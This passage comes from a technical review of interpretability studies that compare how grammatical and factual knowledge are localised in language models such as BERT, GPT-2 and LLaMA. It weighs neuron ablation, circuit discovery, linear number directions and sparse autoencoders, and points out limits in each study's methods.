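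Two models can therefore be equally good at agreement but use different numbers of neurons for it. This makes generalizing from a single trained BERT to all transformers risky, whether that BERT uses few neurons or many.

Duan and colleagues (2025) also followed grammatical units through training. Kryvosheieva and colleagues report that Duan's team scored each unit by how strongly it distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences for one phenomenon compared with others. Ablating the high-scoring units made the model worse at predicting grammatical sentences. Because selective units score higher, this method will tend to find specialised units even if the model relies mostly on units that serve many rules.

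*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) selects neurons by a statistical property instead of a grammatical test. It tracks the 1% of neurons in an early MLP layer with the highest Wasserstein distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ. In the Pythia models, these neurons emerged within roughly the first 50 billion tokens of training. The paper compares their emergence with the growth of grammatical accuracy, but acknowledges that a correlation can't show whether the neurons are specific to syntax, because many other abilities improve over the same period.

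### Neurons for parts of speech

A broader grammatical task gives much larger counts. Saki Norouzi and colleagues identified 5,228 part-of-speech neurons in Llama-3-8B, or 1.1% of the model's MLP neurons, though this total partly reflects their layer-by-layer selection.

Their ablation is more informative. Disabling these neurons changed the predicted word's part of speech in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% for the same number of random neurons. The effect ranged from 22.3% for nouns to 59.2% for adjectives. But the selected neurons all had high attribution scores, so disabling them might disrupt predictions of any kind. A better control would have been to disable the roughly 1,400 high-scoring candidates that failed the test for association with particular word classes, which could have shown whether the effect was specific to grammar.

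Saki Norouzi and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the next word's part of speech based on which of these neurons had high attribution scores. A classifier using only 97 neurons in the last layer was right 91% of the time. The test is partly circular, so this is weaker evidence that the information is compact than it appears. An attribution score measures a neuron's contribution to the word the model predicts, so the pattern of scores already contains information about that word. A probe trained on ordinary activations would avoid this problem.

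### Do different rules use the same units?

Even if each rule depends on a few neurons, grammar as a whole could depend on a great many. This would happen if every rule had its own neurons. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested this possibility by comparing the selected units for all 2,211 pairs of BLiMP sets. Overlap ranged from 0.05% to 86%, and it was generally higher for rules in the same category:

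| Category | Overlap within the category | Overlap with other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement ("those horses") | 68.9% | 10.1% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 40.3% | 9.5% |
| Anaphor agreement ("the girl… herself") | 23.1% | 7.8% |
| Filler-gap dependencies ("What did she buy?") | 13.2% | 5.2% |
| Island effects | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Irregular forms | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| Quantifiers | 2.1% | 3.0% |

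Chance overlap is 1%, so even the lower figures suggest some sharing. The three types of agreement overlapped with one another by 15% to 23%, but with other phenomena by 6% to 8%. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category within the models and that its different types share resources.

Part of the pattern comes from how BLiMP is organised. Eight of its sets test determiner–noun agreement and differ mainly in things such as whether the noun is irregular or follows an adjective. The two sets with 86% overlap differ only in which word changes to create the error. Some other categories group rules with much less in common, so lower overlap within them is unsurprising.

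One of the study's controls also complicates the conclusion. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the grammar intact. The units that responded to these replacements overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%. Because this is somewhat below the overlap between types of agreement, they infer that the agreement units mainly capture syntax. But 13.3% is well above the 6% to 8% overlap between agreement and the rest of grammar, so some of the shared units may respond to any unexpected word, not just to grammatical errors.

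No unit in any of the seven models was selected for all 67 phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues see this as evidence against general-purpose syntax units, but the test is very strict. Even a unit that responded to every kind of grammatical error and had a 95% chance of making the top 1% each time would have only about a 3% chance of making all 67 lists, assuming those chances were independent. One unit in Gemma appeared in 52 of the lists, which may be more significant, since a randomly selected unit would be expected to appear in fewer than one.

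Measuring overlap between individual units can also miss a mechanism that different rules share. Boguraev and colleagues (2025) used causal interventions to study mechanisms shared by several filler-gap constructions, yet Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that the units for such constructions overlap by only 13%. The same mechanism could use a combination of many units, with different ones passing the 1% cut-off for each construction. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that their method may overlook such representations.

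They found a similar mix of shared and separate units across languages. In Gemma, the overlap with English agreement units averaged about 10% for Russian and about 2% for Chinese. Across 57 languages, units for subject-verb agreement overlapped more when the languages had similar syntax (correlation 0.46). Serbo-Croatian and Czech shared 72% of their units, while Tamil and Breton shared none.

We can't tell from these sets how many units are for grammar in total, because the number depends on the cut-off. If the 67 selections overlapped only by chance, they would cover about 49% of a model's units with a 1% cut-off and 28% with a 0.5% cut-off. The real overlap is higher, so both totals would be smaller, but they would still depend mostly on the cut-off.

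Different grammatical rules may therefore use largely different units, even when each rule has its own stable set. Dai and colleagues found much the same pattern for different kinds of fact in BERT, so it would be unfair to compare the total number of units for 67 rules with the number of neurons for a single fact.

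## What happens when one method is applied to both?

Niu and colleagues ran the most direct test of the contrast. Dai and colleagues had developed a procedure to find facts in BERT, and Niu and colleagues applied it to grammatical agreement as well and compared the results. They tested the smaller English BERT, the smallest version of GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA-2 7B, using facts from ParaRel and grammar examples from BLiMP.

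### One neuron for singular and one for plural

Their main experiment used sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" comes right before a noun, as in "Carl cures those horses". They treated each combination of determiner and noun, such as "those horses", as the counterpart of a single fact. They inserted each of the 283 combinations into all 1,000 sentences of the set, hid the determiner, and ran the knowledge-neuron filter on the resulting prompts. Matching one combination to one fact avoids one weakness of Juneja and Agarwal's comparison, which set a single fact against a whole rule.

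In BERT, the filter selected neuron 1094 in layer 9 for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". It selected neuron 2096 in layer 10 for most singular combinations and for no plural ones. The main text gives the selection rate for neuron 2096 as 93% for "this" and 75% for "that", while the appendix gives 88% and 81%.

The filter guarantees that each combination ends up with only a few neurons, but it doesn't force "those horses" and "these ladies" to share one, so the sharing is a real finding. Dai and colleagues found less sharing among facts, where two facts with the same relation had only 1.23 of their roughly four neurons in common. But the comparison is biased towards more sharing in grammar, because there are only four possible determiners, while two capitals almost always have different names.

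The "two neurons" are also only those that the combinations have in common. The appendix lists 37 neurons that passed the filter for at least a few combinations, and a typical combination had two or three. Neuron 1835 in layer 11 passed for about nine in ten singular combinations, slightly more than the neuron Niu and colleagues identified as the singular neuron. They excluded neuron 1835 because it also scored very highly for 3% of the combinations with "these".

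They then zeroed each number neuron and measured how the probabilities of 24 words that can precede a noun changed. Without the plural neuron, every plural word became less likely and most singular words became more likely. The pattern held for words that had played no part in the search, such as "several", "both" and "every", so the neuron does more than promote "these" and "those". Zeroing the singular neuron had a weaker effect in the opposite direction. Niu and colleagues suspect that plural is easier for BERT to detect because many plural nouns have a visible ending. Another possible reason for the weaker effect is that neuron 1835 was still active and could supply much of the same signal.

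Zeroing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely. "Scattered" usually comes before a plural noun but doesn't require one, as in "scattered rioting". Zeroing the neuron had similar but smaller effects on "any", "all", "unified", "single", "unique" and "sole". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not the grammatical rule.

This evidence is ambiguous for some of the words. "Carl cures scattered horses" is grammatical, but "Carl cures scattered horse" isn't, because a singular noun like "horse" needs a determiner. "All horse" has a similar problem. A neuron that tracked grammaticality would therefore also link "scattered" and "all" to plurals in these sentences. But grammaticality doesn't explain why "sole" and "unique" behaved like singular words, since they are just as ungrammatical in "Carl cures ___ horse". Frequency or meaning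 is a better explanation for those two.

### Counts for rules and for facts

Niu and colleagues compare grammar with facts on three measures: the number of neurons that pass for at least 70% of prompts, the value of that threshold after the filter adjusts it, and R², their measure of how consistently the prompts use the same neurons. The ranges below cover the determiner–noun sets (eight in BERT and four in the other two models) and 34 ParaRel relations.

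| Model | Measure | Determiner–noun agreement | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Neurons at 70% | 1.9 to 9.8 | 0.2 to 29.0 |
| BERT | Final threshold | 62% to 78% | 52% to 96% |
| BERT | R² | 0.55 to 0.67 | 0.21 to 0.87 |
| GPT-2 | Neurons at 70% | 0.1 to 1.3 | 1.5 to 42.1 |
| GPT-2 | Final threshold | 45% to 62% | 65% to 95% |
| GPT-2 | R² | 0.15 to 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.76 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | Neurons at 70% | 3.4 to 4.9 | 0.04 to 18.1 |
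| LLaMA-2 7B | Final threshold | 44% to 48% | 36% to 80% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | R² | 0.24 to 0.48 | 0.16 to 0.80 |

Niu and colleagues conclude from the BERT results that grammar and facts are localised to a similar degree. The ranges for facts are so wide that almost any result for grammar would fall inside them, but the medians are also close. The median relation has about 4.5 neurons and an R² of 0.52, and the median agreement set has about 3.3 neurons and an R² of 0.58. This method therefore provides no evidence that grammar is more dispersed in BERT, the model behind the original claim.

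In GPT-2, by contrast, the ranges for grammar and facts don't overlap on any of the three measures. Very few neurons passed consistently for agreement, and R² was low, so the model used different neurons for the same determiner and noun in different sentences. Grammar could be more dispersed in this sense. For lack of space, the paper's main text presents only the BERT results, and its conclusion that the two kinds of knowledge are similar doesn't fit the GPT-2 figures.

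The prompts may explain part of the gap. Each fact has eight or nine rewordings that all mention the same subject, whereas each determiner and noun appeared in 1,000 unrelated sentences. GPT-2 reads only from left to right, so Niu and colleagues had to hide the noun and have the model predict, say, "horses" in a sentence written for another noun. BERT had the same task in four of its eight sets, but its scores were much more consistent, so the model itself seems to matter.

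None of the three measures shows how much of the total score the chosen neurons account for. A participation ratio would, but the paper doesn't give one.

### The count depends on which word is hidden

The difference between two kinds of determiner–noun test in the appendix matters more for the debate than the averages do. Four of the sets test the choice of determiner ("those" or "that" before "horses"), and in BERT the method finds the same two neurons for all four, one for singular and one for plural. The other four test the choice of noun ("store" or "stores" after "that grocery"). For these, the method finds roughly 20 to 35 neurons each for singular and plural in BERT, about 9 to 16 in GPT-2, and about 7 to 10 in LLaMA-2.

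A determiner and its noun must match in number, whether the researcher hides the determiner or the noun. But the choice of hidden word changes how many neurons are found for "determiner–noun agreement" in BERT, which is either one each for singular and plural or a few dozen.

Most of the difference probably comes from variety among nouns. At the 70% threshold, a typical combination has 1.9 to 2.6 neurons when the determiner is hidden and 3.9 to 9.8 when the noun is hidden. Each decision about a noun therefore involves a few more neurons, but the full lists grow much faster, which suggests that different nouns involve different neurons. The scores for "horses" reflect its meaning as well as its number, because Niu and colleagues scored only the correct word and did not compare it with "horse".

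Hiding a noun can also produce a short list. When the hidden word was the subject in BLiMP's subject-verb sets ("The ___ crumples"), Niu and colleagues list only one singular neuron and two plural ones for BERT. All three also appear in the lists for nouns after determiners. BERT may therefore have a few neurons that promote singular or plural nouns in general, along with many tied to particular nouns. The lists also depend partly on judgement, because Niu and colleagues first looked for neurons that recurred and then tested by hand whether suppressing them changed the model's behaviour. They leave the differences in list length for future work.

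Naming a country's capital is more like predicting a hidden noun than a hidden determiner, because each country has a different answer. BERT's median of 4.5 neurons per fact lies between the counts for determiners and most of the noun sets. A researcher using the same model, method and rule could report that grammar is more localised than facts by hiding determiners, or less localised by hiding nouns.

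The lists of neurons for verbs are also short. BERT has up to three neurons for singular verbs and up to two for plural ones. In GPT-2, the same five singular and ten plural neurons appear whether or not a distracting noun comes between subject and verb, so such nouns don't seem to involve additional neurons, at least among those that pass the filter.

A neuron's function can be hard to identify. In LLaMA-2, neuron 5279 in layer 30 appears in the lists for singular nouns and for plural verbs. In English, both usually lack a final "s" ("the dog", "they bark"), so the neuron may respond to a word's form rather than its grammatical number.

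### How often does removing the neurons change the answer?

High attribution scores don't mean that the model depends on these neurons to get the answer right. Suppressing the number neurons lowered BERT's accuracy on the main set of determiners from 100% to 94.8%, the largest effect on BERT's choices that Niu and colleagues found. On the three other sets of this type, accuracy fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points.

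The relevant neuron had the most consistent scores of any in the model, yet BERT still chose the right determiner about 95% of the time without it. Number agreement therefore looks localised from the scores, but much of the knowledge must be elsewhere or have a backup. Removing the top ten or fifty neurons would help to show which, but the paper reports only the small groups that the filter found.

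For facts, Niu and colleagues cite Yunzhi Yao and colleagues (2023), who tested the knowledge-neuron editing method. It changed a fact in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. These figures don't show whether facts are easier or harder to disrupt than agreement, because changing an answer to a chosen new one is more demanding than removing a neuron and seeing whether the model switches between two words. The tests on facts also used GPT-J and T5-XL, while the agreement tests used BERT.

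Both sets of low figures partly reflect how few neurons the researchers changed. Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the ten MLP neurons that their method ranked highest for each factual sentence, and the average probability of the right answer in Llama-7B fell from 21.5% to 9.2%. When they zeroed 100 MLP neurons and 200 similar units inside attention heads, still a tiny share of the model, the probability fell by 99.6%. Zeroing the same number of random units had almost no effect. But they didn't test grammar, and they chose the units separately for each sentence, so they may have removed the model's ability to produce that word in that context, regardless of what knowledge that relied on.

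### Differences between layers

In BERT, nearly all the neurons that Niu and colleagues found were in the top layers, for both grammar and facts. They argue that this refutes earlier work that placed syntax in lower layers than meaning. But their method scores neurons only at the hidden word, so it would miss neurons in other layers that detect a plural noun or a mention of France elsewhere in the sentence.

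Causal tracing, which also restores activations at other positions, did show a difference between facts and grammar. For facts in GPT-2 XL, Niu and colleagues reproduced the usual average pattern, with MLPs mattering most in the middle layers at the subject and attention mattering later at the end of the prompt. They also found a weaker late effect of MLPs. The two-stage pattern disappeared for determiner-noun agreement. For subject-verb agreement, MLPs had their strongest effect around layers 30 to 35, after attention peaked near layer 25.

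Niu and colleagues play down this difference because many individual facts don't show the two stages either. These exceptions are a good reason not to treat the stages as universal, but the averages still differ between facts and agreement. Grammar and facts may therefore follow different routes through GPT-2 XL even if each relies on a similar number of high-scoring neurons at the last step. The traces don't measure dispersion across neurons, since they restore much larger parts of the model.

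### Do these neurons hold knowledge?

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons hold "token expression patterns" rather than grammatical or factual knowledge. Suppressing the neurons rarely changes the model's choice, and it also affects words that the grammatical rule doesn't cover. They also tested whether edits made with ROME, which rewrites a fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer, carry over to closely related statements.

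One test checked symmetry: after an edit that makes Ottawa the capital of Italy, the model should also assign a higher probability to "Ottawa" than to "Rome" when completing "The capital of Italy is". Another checked synonyms and related wording: if an edit changes Anaxagoras's field from philosophy to linguistics, the model should assign a higher probability to "linguist" than to "philosopher". In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, at least 96% of the edits worked on the original prompt, but only 24% to 34% passed the symmetry test, and 52% to 58% passed the synonym test, which compares just two words.

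Some of the symmetry tests are stricter than logic requires. Niu and colleagues also edited Canada's capital to Rome and then expected "Rome is the capital of" to favour Canada over Italy, but the edit doesn't imply that Rome has stopped being Italy's capital. This flaw doesn't explain the failures, because scores were slightly lower on the fairer Ottawa version.

ROME did no better with grammar. After Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is", the model also used "is" in a similar sentence about authors near dancers, but it still used plural verbs in sentences about pilots. The edit changed the verb used with "authors" but not the general rule for subject-verb agreement. This is expected, since ROME ties each edit to the model's representation of one subject.

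The best reply is that these failures are better evidence about the edits than about what the model knew beforehand. If a model stores "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" and "Canada's capital is Ottawa" in separate places, editing one would leave the other intact, even though the model knew both before the edit. Similarly, if number agreement depends on a hundred neurons, changing one or two will seldom reverse the model's choice. That failure would be evidence that the knowledge is dispersed, not that it is missing.

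Word co-occurrence also can't explain everything the models do. In one test, Hanna and colleagues asked five models for the plurals of invented words, as in "First, there was one *trult*. Now there are two". The models got between 86% and 93% right, although they can't have learned from text which words go with "trult". This shows that the models can apply a rule to new words, but not that the rule is stored in MLP neurons. Niu and colleagues themselves argue that researchers should look at attention and the rest of the circuit.

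The dispute over the word "knowledge" has little effect on the comparison. If high-scoring neurons hold only patterns of words, this applies to both Dai and colleagues' factual neurons and the number neurons in BERT. One can still ask which kind of pattern involves more neurons.

### Circuits for grammatical and factual tasks

Hanna and colleagues compared the two kinds of task using whole circuits, which include attention as well as MLPs. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo. Five of their ten tasks were formal:

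- making a verb agree with its subject
- choosing "he" or "she" for an explicitly gendered person
- using "ever" only where grammar allows it
- naming a category ("Roses are a type of flower")
- forming the plural or singular of an invented word.

The other five were functional and involved naming a country's capital, working out who received an object, tracking what is in a box, recalling an object's colour, and choosing a year later than a given one.

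To find a circuit, they used a form of activation patching for grammar and facts alike. They paired each input with a corrupted one that calls for a different answer, such as a prompt about France with one about Italy, and then went through four steps:

1. They represented the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLP layers, plus the model's input and output. An edge connects each node to every later node that reads its output.
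2. They estimated how much the model's performance would change if one edge carried its corrupted signal. The estimate multiplies the change in the signal by the slope of the performance measure, averaged over several points between the normal and corrupted inputs. This is a version of integrated gradients for edges.
3. They ranked the edges by the size of this effect, including edges that work against the right answer.
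4. They kept as few of the top edges as possible while preserving at least 85% of the model's performance when every other edge carried its corrupted signal.

The performance that a circuit preserves is its faithfulness:

F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

Here m is the full model's score on the task, m₀ is its score when everything is corrupted, and m_C is its score when only the circuit is intact. If the full model scores 0.8, the corrupted model −0.8 and the circuit 0.56, then F is 1.36/1.6, or 0.85.

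Every circuit has to reach the same faithfulness, so its size is a reasonable measure of how dispersed a task is across the model's connections. The circuit for subject-verb agreement contained only 0.71% of the edges on average, compared with 3.00% for recalling an object's colour. But the circuit for naming categories, a formal task, was also large, and the one for capitals was among the small functional circuits. Circuit size therefore didn't follow the division between formal and functional tasks, and agreement, the most clearly grammatical task, had one of the smaller circuits.

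This is evidence against a general rule that grammar is more dispersed, but only for connections between large components. Each MLP layer counts as a single node, and every MLP layer appeared in every circuit. An agreement circuit with few edges could still rely on thousands of neurons inside those layers. Hanna and colleagues also measured performance differently for the two tasks. They used the difference between the probabilities of right and wrong forms for verbs, and the difference between two logits for capitals.

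They repeated the analysis with smaller units, which they call neurons. These are coordinates of the vectors that heads and MLPs add to the residual stream, not MLP neurons. The resulting circuits were not much sparser than those made of whole components, which contained about a quarter of the model's nodes on average. At 85% faithfulness, then, neither the grammatical nor the factual circuits consisted of only a handful of these units. However, the method ranks units by an approximation, so a better ranking might give smaller circuits.

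### Why formal tasks can share few connections but transfer better

Hanna and colleagues mainly asked whether formal and functional tasks use separate mechanisms. They first measured overlap, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either one. The median was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one. Nearly all pairs overlapped more than random circuits would. But the formal circuits weren't similar enough to suggest a single network for language, like the one some neuroscientists describe in the human brain.

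Differences in circuit size limit how high the overlap can be. Even if the agreement circuit (0.71% of edges) lay entirely within the circuit for object colours (3.00%), their overlap would be only 0.24.

All the tasks shared connections between MLP layers at every depth of the model, and these accounted for much of the overlap. Removing this "MLP backbone" shrank the circuits by half or more, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

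The second measure, transfer, is how much of one task's performance another task's circuit can preserve. It separated the two groups more clearly than the first measure did. Median transfer was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between the two groups, depending on the direction. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the five formal tasks formed their own cluster. The separation was even clearer for whole components and for individual coordinates.

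These results are compatible because overlap counts every edge equally, whereas transfer depends on how much each edge contributes. Suppose two circuits have 100 edges each and share ten. Their overlap is 10/190, or about 0.05. If those ten edges account for half of the performance on both tasks, each circuit may still preserve a good part of the performance on the other's task. Formal tasks could share a few important edges while differing in many minor ones.

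The transfer scores are still low, with a median of 0.11, so a circuit for one formal task typically preserves about a ninth of the performance on another. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can score well by leaving out components that work against the right answer, so high transfer doesn't prove two mechanisms are the same. They also used only one threshold, 85%.

Overlap between tasks differs from dispersion within a task. Two tasks could each depend on three neurons and share none of them, or each depend on 30,000 and share them all. Hanna and colleagues' overlap and transfer scores therefore measure whether grammar and facts use the same machinery, and only the circuit sizes bear on whether one is more dispersed than the other.

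### Other comparisons across kinds of knowledge

In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024), Yao, Zhang and colleagues built circuits for several kinds of knowledge in GPT-2 Medium. They removed connections, or edges, one at a time and discarded those whose removal made little difference to the answer. The circuits for the three "linguistic" relations had 230 to 573 edges, averaging about 410. The circuits for the four factual relations had 92 to 451 edges, averaging about 290.

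This looks like mild support for the claim that linguistic knowledge is more dispersed, but the linguistic relations were antonyms and the first and last letters of words, none of which tests grammar. Antonyms arguably have to be memorised, much like capitals. The ranges also overlap a good deal, with capital cities at 451 edges and last letters at 230. The circuits also preserved different amounts of performance. On the examples used to build them, the circuit for a fruit's inner colour got 20% of the answers into its top ten, while the one for capitals got all of them. A circuit may therefore be smaller because it left out more of the mechanism.

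Yu and Ananiadou show how much factual knowledge can vary under one method. They compared answers about languages, capitals, countries, colours, months and numerals such as "seven". In GPT-2 Large, attention layers contributed about twelve times as much as MLP layers to answers that name a language, but less than MLP layers to numerals. Llama-7B showed the same reversal, with a smaller gap for languages.

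Related types of fact also shared components. Zeroing the top 1% of attention heads for one type roughly halved the probability of answers of that type, but reduced the probability of answers of unrelated types by less than 10%. A study that compares agreement with capitals alone may therefore get a different result from one that compares it with numerals, even if both studies handle grammar the same way.

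In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) looked for neurons in Llama-2-7B that were specific to a school subject, such as biology or physics, or to one of six languages. They made each question multiple-choice, scored the MLP neurons with a form of integrated gradients, and lowered the scores of neurons that recurred across many questions.

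The method found an average of 12.9 neurons per question for subjects and 15.2 for languages. These counts are weak evidence about dispersion because the method keeps only a fixed number of top-scoring neurons and then removes some of those. The neurons' locations are more informative, with subject-specific neurons clustered in the middle layers and language-specific ones spread more thinly through the model. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model draws on linguistic knowledge at every stage of processing.

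However, a language-specific neuron may have nothing to do with grammar. The language set consisted of factual questions, about a person's birthplace or employer for example, in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Japanese and Russian. A neuron specific to the Japanese questions might respond to Japanese characters, common Japanese words or names that appear often in Japanese text. To isolate grammar, the researchers would have needed to compare correct and incorrect sentences within each language.

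The filter used by Chen and colleagues may even remove grammatical neurons. It discards neurons that score highly across many questions, and they report that some of these promote common words such as "and" and "the". This is a sensible way to find neurons specific to biology, but a neuron that helps with grammar in every English sentence would be among the first removed.

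## Does the answer change if the units are not neurons?

A model can represent something compactly and still spread it over many neurons. The natural unit may be a direction, a fixed pattern of activation across several neurons. Counting neurons would then be a poor way to measure how compact the knowledge is.

### One feature across four neurons

Suppose a layer has four neurons, and the model represents "the subject is plural" by the direction

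d = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2

The feature's direction is d = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, where dividing by 2 gives d a length of 1. When the feature is present with strength 6, the activations are (3, 3, 3, 3). All four neurons contribute equally, so the participation ratio is 4, the highest possible. If we describe the same activations using rotated axes, the first of which points along d, the vector becomes (6, 0, 0, 0) and the participation ratio falls to 1, although the model has not changed.

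A second feature can use the same neurons. If its direction is e = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 and its strength is 2, the activations become (4, 4, 2, 2). Every neuron now responds to both features, but later layers can still recover both, because multiplying the activations by d and summing gives 6, and doing the same with e gives 2.

Four neurons allow only four directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a network represents more than four features with them, so some directions must overlap and interfere. If a fifth feature had the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) and a strength of 2, reading along d would give 1 even with the first feature absent. A network can tolerate such errors if few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small artificial networks do pack features this way. In real models, single neurons often respond to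 unrelated things. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues cite an example in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Dispersion over neurons doesn't rule out a compact code. But a participation ratio of 1 after a rotation proves little by itself, since the axes can always be rotated so that one points along any given vector. The ratio becomes informative if the same direction also works for sentences that weren't used to find it.

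Rotating the axes is more natural in the residual stream than among MLP neurons. Little in a transformer's design ties features to particular coordinates of the residual stream, so the coordinate counts by Kryvosheieva and colleagues depend partly on an arbitrary choice of axes. Features are more likely to line up with individual MLP neurons, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately.

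Counting directions also measures something different from counting neurons. If a thousand MLP neurons each added a thousandth of the same vector to the residual stream, the signal would occupy one direction, but no single neuron would contribute much to it.

### Eight directions for singular and plural

The clearest evidence of a compact code for grammar comes from the smaller English BERT, whose residual stream has 768 coordinates. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) trained a simple classifier to tell singular subjects from plural ones from their vectors. The classifier's weights gave one direction. They removed that direction from the vectors, trained a new classifier on what was left, and repeated this until they had eight directions.

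They then changed BERT's vectors along these directions while it chose between "is" and "are" in sentences like "The author that the teachers admire [MASK] happy". If h is a vector, b₁ to b₈ are the directions and λⱼ is the size of h along bⱼ, the change is

h ← h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λ₈b₈)

Setting α to 1 erases the information in these directions, and setting it to 2 reverses it. With α at 5 and the change applied to every token at layer 8, BERT's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 15.4%. By comparison, when Niu and colleagues zeroed BERT's plural neuron, the model still got the determiner right about 95% of the time.

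The two interventions aren't equally strong. An α of 5 multiplies each λⱼ by −4, which goes well beyond swapping singular for plural. Weaker settings had smaller effects of the same kind. Hao and Linzen tried at most eight directions, so eight isn't a measured minimum, and a larger set might have had a stronger effect.

The directions seem specific to number. When Hao and Linzen applied the change only to words other than nouns and verbs, BERT predicted those words as well as before. Using eight random directions instead made its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, about 53 times higher. This contrast is partly expected, because a word with no grammatical number should have values near zero along the number directions, and multiplying those by −4 changes little. The main result also held in 25 versions of BERT trained from different random starting points.

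BERT encoded number in few directions, but in the middle layers it spread the information over several tokens. Changing only the subject's vector at layer 8 left accuracy at 57.5%. Accuracy didn't fall further because some sentences had a second cue to number, such as "admires" in "The author that admires the teachers". In those sentences, changing the subject's vector had no effect, either alone or together with the vector for the second cue. In sentences without a second cue, changing the subject alone in layers 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. By the last layers, the information had moved to the masked verb, and changes along directions found at that position lowered accuracy to 7.6% at layer 12.

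### Learning a direction from its effect

Distributed alignment search, developed by Geiger and colleagues, chooses a direction by the effect of changing it. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) applied the simplest version, which learns one direction, to the Pythia models.

A filler-gap construction has a word or phrase that belongs, in meaning, somewhere later in the sentence. "I know who the man liked" can end there, because "who" is the object of "liked". "I know that the man liked" still needs an object, such as "him". The method uses such pairs as follows:

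1. Run the model on the first sentence and save its vector s at one token and layer.
2. Run it on the second sentence, where the vector at the same place is b.
3. Replace b's component along a direction a, which has length 1, with that of s: b ← b + (s · a − b · a)a.
4. Keep the model's weights fixed and adjust a until the model continues the second sentence as it would the first, with a full stop instead of "him".

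The search can change only one dimension of the vector, so if it works on new sentences, one direction at that place carries enough information to switch the model's behaviour.

Boguraev and colleagues trained directions on seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses and clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked"). They also trained directions on six of the constructions and tested them on the seventh. These directions had a significantly larger effect on the held-out construction than on either of two controls. One control was subject-verb agreement. The other used the same choice between a full stop and "him", but the choice depended on whether the verb takes an object ("liked") or doesn't ("ran"). The smaller effect on this second control makes it unlikely that the directions simply promote full stops.

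The sharing was incomplete. Transfer was stronger when the missing objects were both animate or both inanimate, and noticeably weaker for embedded questions and relative clauses. Directions trained on one-clause sentences lost much of their effect around the first verb of two-clause sentences. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) describes the result as a shared representation to which the constructions contribute unequally, with frequent ones such as questions supporting rarer ones such as topicalisation ("Actually, the boy, the man liked"). But Boguraev and colleagues found much more transfer to pseudo-clefts ("Who the man liked was…") than to topicalisation, which received surprisingly little for such a rare construction.

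The effect sizes are hard to compare with Hao and Linzen's because Boguraev and colleagues did not report how often the model's choice flipped. They instead measured the change in the odds of the two continuations and divided it by the effect on the constructions used in training. They also trained the "one direction" separately at each token position and layer. Still, the transfer shows how constructions can share a direction even though Kryvosheieva and colleagues found little overlap between the constructions' units.

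### Sparse autoencoders

Distributed alignment search needs a researcher to say in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks activations into features without being told what any of them mean. It is a small network trained to rewrite each activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Each vᵢ is the direction of one learned feature, each fᵢ is that feature's activation, and b is a constant. The full set of directions is called a dictionary, and it usually holds many more features than x has coordinates. Training minimises

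(distance between x and its reconstruction) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

where no fᵢ can be negative. The first term rewards accuracy. The second penalises activation, so most features stay at zero for any given x. After training, researchers can score or ablate the features just as they would neurons.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained autoencoders on every layer of Pythia-70M, with 64 features for each coordinate. They used integrated gradients and pairs of singular and plural sentences to rank the features by their effect on subject-verb agreement. They then replaced all activations outside the top-ranked set with averages. Across four sentence structures, fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the model's performance on average, while preserving half took about 1,500 "neurons".

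The "neurons" in this comparison were coordinates of the residual stream and of the vectors that attention and MLP blocks add to it, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks that agreement is compact in features and dispersed in neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* repeated the test with MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. With integrated gradients, they were still somewhat larger than circuits of learned features. The gap closed when Arora, Wu and colleagues instead used an attribution method that replaces the model's non-linear steps with linear approximations while computing the scores. About 200 neurons then reproduced nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb.

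For agreement, then, learned features are not clearly more compact than the right kind of neuron. The figure of 200 counts a neuron twice if it matters at two tokens. The test also replaced only the activations of other MLP neurons, so attention kept running.

The count of under 100 nodes includes error terms, which represent the 1% to 15% of variance in the activations that the autoencoders failed to capture. Each error term counts as one node but can point in any direction. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms for the residual stream, the model's performance fell sharply. The average also hides differences between structures. For agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", a circuit with 86 nodes preserved only 21% of the performance.

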